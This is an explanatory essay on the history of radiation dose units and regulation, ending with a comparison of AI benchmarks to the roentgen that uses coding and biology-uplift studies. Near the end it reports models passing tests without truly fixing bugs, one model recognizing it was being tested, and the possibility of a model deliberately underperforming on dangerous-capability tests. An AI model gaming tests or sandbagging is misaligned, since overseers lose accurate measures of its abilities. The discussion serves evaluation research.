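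Concern about inherited mutations led to the 1956 cut. Fallout from bomb tests was giving small doses to nearly everyone in the Northern Hemisphere, and since Hermann Muller's fruit-fly experiments of 1927 most geneticists had believed that mutations rise in proportion to dose, with no threshold. Tada points out that the animal experiments behind this belief did not use low doses or low dose rates. Once the committees accepted that there was no threshold, they could no longer promise a limit that prevented all harm and had to decide how much harm was acceptable.

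The 1990 cut has the best human evidence behind it. Physicists had recalculated the doses at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and according to Tada, the estimated risk rose about fourfold. The ICRP cut the public limit from 5 millisieverts a year to 1 in 1985, then added the five-year limit for workers in 1990. It introduced effective dose in the same 1990 document, which could give the mistaken impression that the new quantity had lowered the limit.

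Changing the quantity could still matter a good deal when the number stayed at 50. In 1965 the ICRP had separate yearly limits of 5 rem for the gonads and red marrow, 30 rem for the thyroid, skin and bone, and 15 rem for most other single organs. A worker whose lungs alone were irradiated could receive 150 millisieverts to them. The 1977 factor for the lungs was 0.12, so the new limit allowed

50 ÷ 0.12 = 417 millisieverts

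or nearly three times as much. But suppose another worker, with a mixture of radioactive materials in the body, had every organ at its 1965 limit. With the 1977 factors, the effective dose equivalent would be

0.25 × 50 + 0.12 × 50 + 0.12 × 150 + 0.15 × 150 + 0.03 × 300 + 0.03 × 300 + 0.30 × 150 = 122 millisieverts

for the gonads, marrow, lungs, breast, thyroid, bone and remaining organs in turn. That is more than twice the new limit.

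The United States did not adopt the 1990 cut. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors and most uses of radioactive material, revised its rules in 1991, mostly along the lines of the ICRP's 1977 recommendations. It kept the worker limit at 5 rem (50 millisieverts) a year, citing its regulatory experience. The limit was meant to make a radiation worker's risk of dying from a cancer caused by the job roughly match the risk of death in other industries.

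NRC staff later tried to update the rules. In 2012 the commissioners let them work on newer dose calculations but refused to consider a lower worker limit or to replace rads and rems with SI units. A 2014 request for public views drew 90 individual comments and about 3,000 form letters. Most commenters opposed the revision, largely because they doubted that the safety benefit would justify the cost, and the NRC dropped it in 2016.

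### Why no instrument measures effective dose

Effective dose depends on the average doses to many organs, which a detector at one point cannot measure. Physicists instead calculate it by simulating how radiation passes through computer models of the reference person. The result depends on which way the person is facing, because organs such as the breasts and stomach lie nearer the front.

Safety staff still need quantities they can measure, so in 1985 the ICRU introduced operational quantities. Each is defined at a single point and is meant to slightly overestimate the effective dose. There are two main ones.

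Survey meters and fixed monitors measure ambient dose equivalent, written H*(10). Its definition replaces the body with a sphere of tissue-like material 30 centimeters across. The definition treats the radiation at the point of measurement as if it covered the whole sphere evenly and came from one direction. H*(10) is the absorbed dose 10 millimeters below the sphere's surface, on the side facing the radiation, multiplied by the quality factor Q. Real radiation may come from several directions, so a good survey meter should respond equally to all of them.

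Badges measure personal dose equivalent, Hp(10), which is the dose equivalent 10 millimeters deep in the wearer's body, beneath the badge. Other versions use a depth of 3 millimeters for the lens of the eye and 0.07 millimeter for the skin. *Mobile head CT with integrated radiation shielding reduces the need for additional personal protective equipment* describes area and personal measurements at a Stockholm hospital. Researchers hung area dosimeters on the walls for three months, 130 centimeters above the floor, and two nurses wore small detectors on each side of their protective glasses.

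### From a badge to a legal record

Many badges contain crystals that trap electrons when radiation strikes them and give off light when heated later. A higher dose produces more light. To find how much light corresponds to a millisievert, a calibration laboratory fixes a badge to a slab that stands in for the chest and exposes both to a beam of cesium-137 gamma rays.

Suppose the air kerma at the badge, measured without the slab, is 1 milligray. The standard conversion for these gamma rays is 1.21 millisieverts of Hp(10) per milligray. If the heated crystal gives 1,210 units of light, each unit corresponds to 0.001 millisievert of Hp(10).

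A worker then wears a similar badge for three months, and it gives 700 units. A control badge, stored away from any source, gives 200 units from natural radiation. The difference corresponds to 0.5 millisievert, and the dosimetry service reports that figure to the employer. If the worker has also inhaled radioactive dust, the employer adds the committed dose from the dust, which specialists calculate from measurements such as the radioactivity in urine. The regulator compares the total with the limit.

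This procedure treats 0.5 millisievert of Hp(10) as 0.5 millisievert of effective dose. Otto (2025), in *The New Operational Quantity Ambient Dose in Environmental Radiation Monitoring*, describes this substitution as customary when readings are well below the limits. It works for most workers, but its accuracy depends on the energy of the radiation.

| Photon energy | Operational quantity compared with effective dose |
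|---|---|
| Below about 50 keV | Too high, by up to five times at a single energy and about two times for real X-ray beams |
| 70 keV to 3 MeV | Acceptable, though typically at least 15 percent high above 200 keV |
| Above about 10 MeV | Too low |

Photons of 20 or 30 keV easily reach a depth of 10 millimeters, but few get to the lungs or stomach, so the dose at that depth is much higher than the average over the organs. At very high energies, the dose at 10 millimeters is lower than the organ average. The electrons that the photons free travel several centimeters, so the dose is still building up at that depth, as it does under the skin in a cobalt-60 beam.

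A badge can also give a wrong reading because of where it is worn. If the source is behind the wearer, the body shields a badge on the chest and the reading is too low.

The energy problem matters most in hospitals. *A dosimetry innovation using hybrid pixel detectors in interventional theatres* (2026) puts the overestimate at about a factor of two for photons below 100 keV, the range that matters for staff working beside X-ray machines. A cardiologist with 10 millisieverts on record may have received only about 5. The error is on the safe side, but it exaggerates the risk of hospital work compared with a nuclear plant job with the same badge reading.

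### ICRU Report 95

The ICRU sphere dates from a time when computer models of the whole body were much harder to use. ICRU Report 95, published jointly with the ICRP and dated 2020, drops the sphere and defines new quantities using the same body models and weighting factors as effective dose.

Ambient dose, H*, replaces ambient dose equivalent. For particles of a given energy, it is the highest effective dose they could give the reference person from any of the standard directions. For photons, the dose is highest from the front at low energies, from behind starting at about 7 MeV, and from all sides at once at still higher energies. Personal dose, Hp, replaces personal dose equivalent and is the effective dose for the direction from which the radiation arrives. Doses to the skin and the lens of the eye become absorbed doses in grays. The report also extends the system from photons, electrons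 and neutrons to protons, muons, pions and helium ions.

The instruments would give the same signal as before. What changes is the correct value to compare it with:

new response = old response × H*(10) ÷ H*

Otto, of the European physics laboratory CERN, applied this formula to published data for several instruments. A Geiger counter and a pressurized ionization chamber would both read about 15 percent too high. Recalibration would fix that, because their metal casings already stop most of the low-energy photons that cause the large errors. Passive dosimeters, which hang on a site fence for months, would be harder to correct. One of them would read more than five times too high at 15 keV. Metal filters could correct this but would also make the dosimeter less sensitive, which is a problem when it may receive only a few millisieverts in a year. Instruments that record the energy of each photon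 would need little more than new conversion figures.

German radiation specialists discussed the change at a workshop in Munich in November 2024, and Birschwilks, Azimzadeh and colleagues (2025) set out the arguments in *Fit for purpose*. They accept that the new definitions remove the errors at both ends of the energy range and fit better with effective dose. But monitoring services have spent decades improving the present badges, many of which would need replacing. Some new designs would need extra detectors, and poorer countries might keep the old system, so a worker who moved between countries could have doses recorded in two different quantities.

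They also worry that some hospital workers might use less shielding, because their readings would suddenly drop by about half without any change in the radiation.

Their most awkward objection is that an instrument designed to measure effective dose depends on the tissue weighting factors. The ICRP may change these around 2030, and a badge designed for today's values might no longer match the quantity. Otto makes the same point, and his calculations of how effective dose would change with new factors suggest that the mismatch would be largest at the low energies where the new quantities are supposed to help most.

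The new ambient dose creates a different problem for aircrew dosimetry. Airlines calculate crew doses with computer models, and physicists check the models with tissue-equivalent proportional counters, gas-filled detectors that record how densely each particle ionizes. They use these readings to get Q and then H*(10). Calculating the new quantity requires knowing which particles struck the body from outside, which the counters do not record. The German Aerospace Center, DLR (2023), concludes that the new recommendation "effectively" rules out these measurements.

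The case for changing is strongest at high-energy accelerators, where current instruments can underestimate the dose. In hospitals, the change would improve accuracy rather than safety, and it would be expensive. That may explain the response to the 2017 draft, which DLR summarizes as mostly favorable in principle but opposed in practice.

No general switch has happened yet. The ICRU asked for gradual and prudent adoption, and in June 2026 Hajek, de Souza Santos and colleagues wrote in *Advancing Radiation Protection* that the decision was still to come. The International Atomic Energy Agency, Hajek's employer, had prepared a technical document on the costs and the gaps in knowledge, and was planning workshops in Africa, Latin America and the Asia-Pacific region. Manufacturers still design instruments for the 1985 quantities.

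### Where the older quantities survive

American survey meters often still have a scale in milliroentgens per hour, and state rules allow for this. For example, Oregon Administrative Rules' *Units of Exposure and Dose* still defines the roentgen alongside the rad, gray, rem and sievert.

For cesium-137 gamma rays, an inspector can read an old milliroentgen scale as millirems with an error of only about 5 percent. One roentgen of these gamma rays is an air kerma of about 8.8 milligrays. At 1.20 millisieverts of ambient dose equivalent, H*(10), per milligray, that is 10.5 millisieverts, or 1.05 rem. For 60 keV X-rays the conversion is 1.74 millisieverts per milligray, so one roentgen is about 1.5 rem, and treating the two units as equal would understate the ambient dose equivalent by a third.

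Oregon's rule also resembles the 1950s practice of reporting neutrons by number. If neutrons are easier to count than their dose is to measure, and their energies are unknown, a surveyor may treat 25 million neutrons per square centimeter as one rem. For other radiations, the rule refers to the federal table of quality factors, which still gives high-energy protons a factor of 10, while the ICRP has used 2 since 2007.

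Calibration laboratories now use air kerma where they once used exposure. They multiply it by a published coefficient to get whichever operational quantity an instrument should show, so a badge reading in millisieverts can still start from a free-air chamber measurement.

Doctors have never needed the sievert for radiotherapy, because they usually treat with photons and judge a dose in grays by its effects on earlier patients.

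### The American dispute over the basis of the limits

Besides meeting the limits, employers must keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" below them, a principle known as ALARA. It follows from the linear no-threshold model, in which every dose carries some risk, so even a dose below the limit is worth reducing.

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to reconsider both the linear no-threshold model and ALARA, and to consider "determinate" limits, meaning fixed values. The order asserts that both ideas "lack sound scientific basis", according to the American Institute of Physics' news service. Its wider aim is to raise American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050.

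The NRC had considered the question four years earlier, when it ruled on three petitions filed in 2015. The petitioners argued that low doses are beneficial and asked the agency to drop the linear model, double the worker limit to 10 rem, and give the public the same limit as workers. The NRC denied the petitions in 2021 on the grounds that no authoritative advisory body supported using that idea as a basis for regulation.

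On July 1, 2026, the NRC proposed new rules that it describes as maintaining the existing dose limits for workers and the public (NRC, 2026). The rules would replace ALARA with specified measures that employers would have to take, which would become stricter as doses approached the limit. Workers could exceed some annual limits under a planned extension if they stayed within a limit covering several years. The proposal appeared in the Federal Register on July 15, with comments due by August 31, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026).

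The NRC's reasoning is milder than the order's. The agency calls its existing standards sound and science-based, and says the main problem is how people apply them. ALARA gives no clear point at which a dose is low enough, and inspectors may enforce it inconsistently. Companies also spend very different sums to avoid the same dose, and those sums are generally well above the NRC's guideline value. The agency expects the changes to save the industry about $9.5 million a year, a small amount for the nuclear power industry.

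The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) objects that the NRC confirmed the science behind the linear model while weakening the rules that rest on it. McDermott's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (2026) quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, replying to such concerns that the agency was "just removing the ambiguity". Nieh expected little change at existing large reactors, and the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* notes that companies could keep their present programs.

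ALARA matters to the extent that it keeps doses far below the limit. A worker who received 50 millisieverts every year for 40 years would accumulate 2 sieverts. At the ICRP's nominal 4.2 percent per sievert for workers, that is a detriment of about 8 percent, which few people would call comparable to the risk of an ordinary safe job. The limit is tolerable largely because hardly anyone receives that much every year of a career. If doses did rise, using badge readings in place of effective dose would also become less safe, since this is customary only well below the limits.

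In July, the NRC expected to finish its rule within months. *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported on August 27 that the agency was still preparing to drop ALARA. The Energy Department, which has its own nuclear sites, had already stopped using the principle.

The proposal would also let American companies calculate doses with newer methods, including those from the ICRP's 2007 recommendations, instead of the 1977 ones. A worker who received 100 millisieverts to the thyroid and nothing elsewhere would have a whole-body total of 3 millisieverts under the 1977 factors and 4 under the 2007 factors. Two companies could then record different doses for identical exposures, in the same unit and under the same limit.

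## Do AI benchmarks have the same problem as the roentgen?

Benchmark scores share the roentgen's main fault, and it is harder to correct for AI than it was for X-rays. Developers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Like a reading in roentgens, a benchmark score is convenient, and other laboratories can repeat the measurement. But regulators want to know how much harm a model could do, just as the early safety committees cared about injuries, while the roentgen measured ionization in air.

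Radiation scientists relate a reading in roentgens to cancer risk in stages. The f-factor converts roentgens to absorbed dose, agreed weighting factors account for the type of radiation, and studies of exposed people link the result to cancer. A benchmark score needs similar conversions.

| | Radiation | Software | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convenient reading | Ions made in air | Share of AI-written fixes that pass automated tests | Share of written questions a model gets right |
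| Closer to the outcome | Energy absorbed in tissue | Share of fixes that a project would accept | Share of novices who complete laboratory work with AI help |
| Harm | Burns and cancers | Damage from faulty software | Disease outbreaks |

Some writers have drawn lessons about AI from radiation or the science of measurement. The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* compares AI with toxic chemicals and ionizing radiation. In the 1970s, American agencies reached very different risk estimates from the same studies because they made different assumptions about low doses. A National Academy of Sciences report later advised them to separate estimating the size of a risk from deciding what to do about it. The essay recommends the same separation for AI, because a developer's choice of test can determine in advance whether a model looks fit for release.

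*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) argues that AI evaluation makes little use of metrology, the science of measurement, and that researchers often cannot compare their results. The paper proposes common definitions and scales. Britain's National Physical Laboratory, where Taylor compared free-air chambers in 1931, now also works on AI. Its *Getting the Measure of AI* (2026) recommends shifting from measuring models to measuring their effects in the real world.

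None of these works compares benchmarks with the roentgen. The comparison is new and depends on two cases in which researchers measured both the convenient score and something closer to the outcome.

### Passing tests and writing usable code

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, became a standard test of AI programming. It contains 500 real problem reports from 12 open-source projects. The model receives a report and the code from before the fix, then changes the code without seeing the tests that will check it. The changes pass if they make certain failing tests succeed without breaking others.

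Maintainers of open-source projects decide which patches to merge into the shared code. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 patches by five AI models, without telling them where the patches came from. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already accepted, and would have merged only 68 percent of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. If maintainers would merge 34 percent of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 50 percent.

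The models passed the tests in 265 of 475 attempts, or 56 percent. Their adjusted merge rate averaged about 24 points lower, or roughly 32 percent. Dividing one by the other gives

32 ÷ 56 = 0.57

so each patch that passed the tests was worth a little over half a mergeable patch. This number does the same job as the f-factor.

The gap between test results and maintainers' judgments varies, like the f-factor for bone. It was about 18 points in one project and 23 in another. The models also failed for different reasons. GPT-5's patches had much worse code quality than those from Anthropic's models. Compared with its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced more patches that passed the tests without properly fixing the problem. Two models with the same score could therefore produce different amounts of usable code.

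METR also found that merge rates were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. The evidence for this is weak, because the standard error is 5.5 points, and when only the leading models are included, the difference falls to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. METR also warns that each model had one attempt, while human programmers revise their work after a review. Better instructions or a second attempt might fix many of the rejected patches, so 0.57 applies to one way of using these models.

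The tests also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the problems. Some tests required a particular function name that the problem report never mentioned, and others checked for features that the report left out.

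That makes about 82 flawed problems, or at least 16 percent of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had earlier put the share at 5 to 10 percent, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed". When METR's maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests, they found only one problem in 27 where the tests had rejected a valid patch. But METR's sample was small, and OpenAI had picked the problems that were hardest for its model.

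OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. Every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the task, for at least some problems. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of both the report and the fix. In February 2026, OpenAI concluded that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful improvement in real programming. It stopped reporting the scores and recommended a harder test called SWE-Bench Pro.

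OpenAI withdrew that recommendation within months. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the leading models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. It estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken, some because their tests are too strict and others because their tests check so little that an incomplete fix can pass.

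### Grading code the way a maintainer would

One response is to build the maintainers' judgment into the score. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the coding company Cognition. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote its 150 tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. For every task they listed "blockers", faults that would stop them merging a patch, and less serious criteria, each with a weight. A patch with any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted total of the criteria it meets.

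One task asks for a single function that prints every warning message in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of each long warning and the old method for the rest. The program printed the same text, so the patch would have passed an ordinary test. The maintainer counted the fault as a blocker because a later change to the function would affect only the first line of a long warning. Opus 4.8 scored 13.4 percent on the 50 hardest tasks, the highest of any model, and 51.8 percent on all 150.

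Experts choose FrontierCode's weights by judgment, as they do the ICRP's weighting factors, and changing the weights would change a model's score even if the model stayed the same. FrontierCode also uses language models to grade qualities such as readability, which adds another source of error. Cognition, which also makes a coding agent, estimates that FrontierCode misclassifies 81 percent fewer solutions than SWE-Bench Pro.

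Even a perfect merge rate would measure usefulness rather than harm. A maintainer may reject a harmless patch for its style or merge one with a hidden security flaw.

### Answering questions and working in a laboratory

In biology, the concern is that AI could give an untrained person the skills to make a dangerous virus. Benchmarks test this with written questions. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outscoring 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Two studies then tested how much largely the same mid-2025 models helped novices, and got very different results.

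Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95% CI: 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them.

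In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models with their safety filters off. The participants had eight weeks and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions beyond the goals. The main measure was how many completed three core tasks that model steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

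Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but with only nine successes, the confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial could therefore have missed a real benefit. Its planners had expected success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without.

Other results from the trial favor AI slightly. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. At 21 of the 22 steps tracked, more of the AI group got through. A statistical model that combined all the tasks estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's own summary, notes that smaller tasks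 are better at revealing a difference between the groups but are less direct evidence that someone could finish the whole job.

People who exchanged more text with the models were not significantly more likely to grow cells successfully, although the estimate was imprecise. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

A simple reading is that the benchmarks measured knowledge, while novices lacked the manual skills that come only from practice. A later analysis of the participants' chats and notebooks complicates this. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked at how people with AI chose pieces of DNA to assemble, a step that needs only a computer. The trial had counted 56 of 60 people as requesting the right materials. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right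 pieces and the right method, and 12 of those succeeded. At the hands-on stage, then, the success rate may have been as high as

12 ÷ 29 = 41 percent

rather than 12 out of 56, or 21 percent. The models had often given wrong advice, and the analysis found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. Newer models might therefore help novices considerably more. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites evidence that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from manufactured DNA. It also concludes that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work.

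Benchmark designers are trying to make their tests more like real laboratory work. *LABBench2* (2026) gives models the same kinds of biology tasks as an earlier test, but with open-ended answers and documents that the model has to find or read for itself. Accuracy fell by 26 to 46 percent, depending on the model. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because the clean charts in published papers may hide the ambiguity of everyday results.

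*ABC-Bench* (2026) included one check in a physical laboratory, where an OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions for a robot that successfully assembled DNA. With a robot, the result doesn't depend on a novice's manual skill, so wider use of robots could make benchmark scores a better guide to what people can do.

### From a trial result to an outbreak

Even a precise trial would not show how laboratory skill converts to harm. Parry, Williams and colleagues come closest to supplying that conversion in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). Before the results of Active Site's trial came out, the median respondent expected 27 percent of the AI group to succeed, about five times the actual figure.

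Survey respondents also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least a trillion dollars in damage. The median estimate was 0.3 percent, and it fell to 0.2 percent among those who answered again after learning the trial's results. When respondents imagined a repeat of the trial with 25 percent success with AI and 5 percent without, their median estimate was 0.7 percent. If half the novices succeeded, it was 1.3 percent.

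These figures give a rough conversion from skill to risk, but they are opinions, and they varied widely. In the first survey, the middle half of the outbreak estimates ran from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. For radiation, an ICRP task group could narrow the correction for low doses to between about 1 and 3 because it had studies of cells, animals and hundreds of thousands of people with recorded doses. Nobody has comparable records for AI and outbreaks, and collecting them would require disastrous outbreaks to happen.

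### Where the comparison holds

The roentgen worked within a stated range, up to about 3 MeV, and biology benchmarks had a useful range too. According to a second post by METR (2026), companies could once rely on these benchmarks to help rule out risk, because models scored worse than experts. A model that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to teach a novice much. Once models passed the experts, a high score no longer showed how large the danger was.

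METR's comparison with maintainers shows that researchers can also measure how benchmark scores convert to acceptable work. A SWE-bench Verified score is more useful to a buyer who knows that, for the models METR studied, about half the passing patches would need more work. Benchmarks can still rank models if the conversion is similar for all of them.

For biology, METR proposes running randomized trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that companies apply to each new model between trials. This closely resembles the way laboratories calibrated hospital instruments, with the trial in the role of the free-air chamber and the benchmark in the role of the hospital's thimble chamber.

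### Where it fails

The relationship between benchmark scores and trial results can change with each new model, as the DNA-assembly mistakes illustrate, so a calibration from mid-2025 may be badly wrong for a model released a year later. A thimble chamber also needed its calibration checked, but the relationship between ions in air and energy absorbed in muscle stayed the same.

AI evaluation also has no counterpart to energy per kilogram. Absorbed dose could replace exposure because it applied to every radiation and every material, and physicists could check it by independent methods. A mergeable software patch and a flask of healthy cells share no such quantity. Perrier notes that researchers lack a sound basis for combining, or even ranking, attributes such as capability and reliability. Measurements closer to the outcome can also be less consistent. National laboratories agree on the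 gray to within about half a percent, whereas the maintainers in METR's study would have rejected almost a third of the human-written patches that their projects had already accepted.

Unlike an X-ray beam, which delivers the same dose whether or not it is being measured, an AI model may behave differently when tested. While solving one SWE-bench problem that was nearly impossible without outside knowledge, GPT-5.2 recalled a detail from the project's release notes and wrote in its reasoning that "Hidden tests will check new behavior." In that case, recognizing the test raised the model's score. On a test of dangerous skills, a model that recognized the test could score low on purpose, which would make it look safer than it is.

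AI benchmarks also wear out faster. The roentgen stayed practically the same size from 1928 onward, while OpenAI rejected SWE-bench Verified 18 months after its launch. Developers compete on benchmark scores, whereas nobody designs X-ray tubes to produce more ions per unit of dose, and AI models learn from public web pages that may contain the answers.

Cognition has tried to prevent this by keeping its tasks private. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* says that the updated test gives zero to any run that looks up the solution online. But secrecy also keeps outsiders from inspecting the tasks the way Taylor and his British colleagues inspected their chambers.

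### Are proxies the only timely evidence?

The strongest argument for relying on benchmarks is that anything better takes too long. METR says that companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Active Site's trial took four people more than a year to set up and eight weeks to run, and four new frontier models came out during those eight weeks. A regulator who waited for such a trial would always be judging an old model.

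Radiation protection offers some support for acting on a proxy. The rough limits that committees set in roentgens in the 1930s, and later tightened, still protected people better than no limits.

The slowness of trials is a stronger objection than their cost. METR puts the cost of Active Site's trial at $1.9 million, and estimates that the virology benchmark cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench, the predecessor of LABBench2, $2.9 million. Developers can rerun a benchmark on each new model for little money, but that advantage shrinks if models outscore the experts within months. Trials are also being used for other risks. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes one for the UK AI Security Institute, in which 157 people attempted hacking exercises between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with AI tools.

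A fast proxy can still mislead in either direction. Experts who had seen models beat virologists on written questions expected far too much of the novices in Active Site's 2025 trial. Anyone who relies on that trial may underestimate newer models. METR thinks trials might underestimate what AI can do, because participants may be slow to learn to use it well. In Active Site's trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model.

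METR also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed. A company can then act on a high score without knowing exactly how much harm it implies, much as a safety committee acts on a dose limit that includes a margin. But releasing a model first and running the trial afterward works only if the company can tighten its safeguards later. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep a copy, and the developer cannot recall those copies if a trial six months later finds harm.
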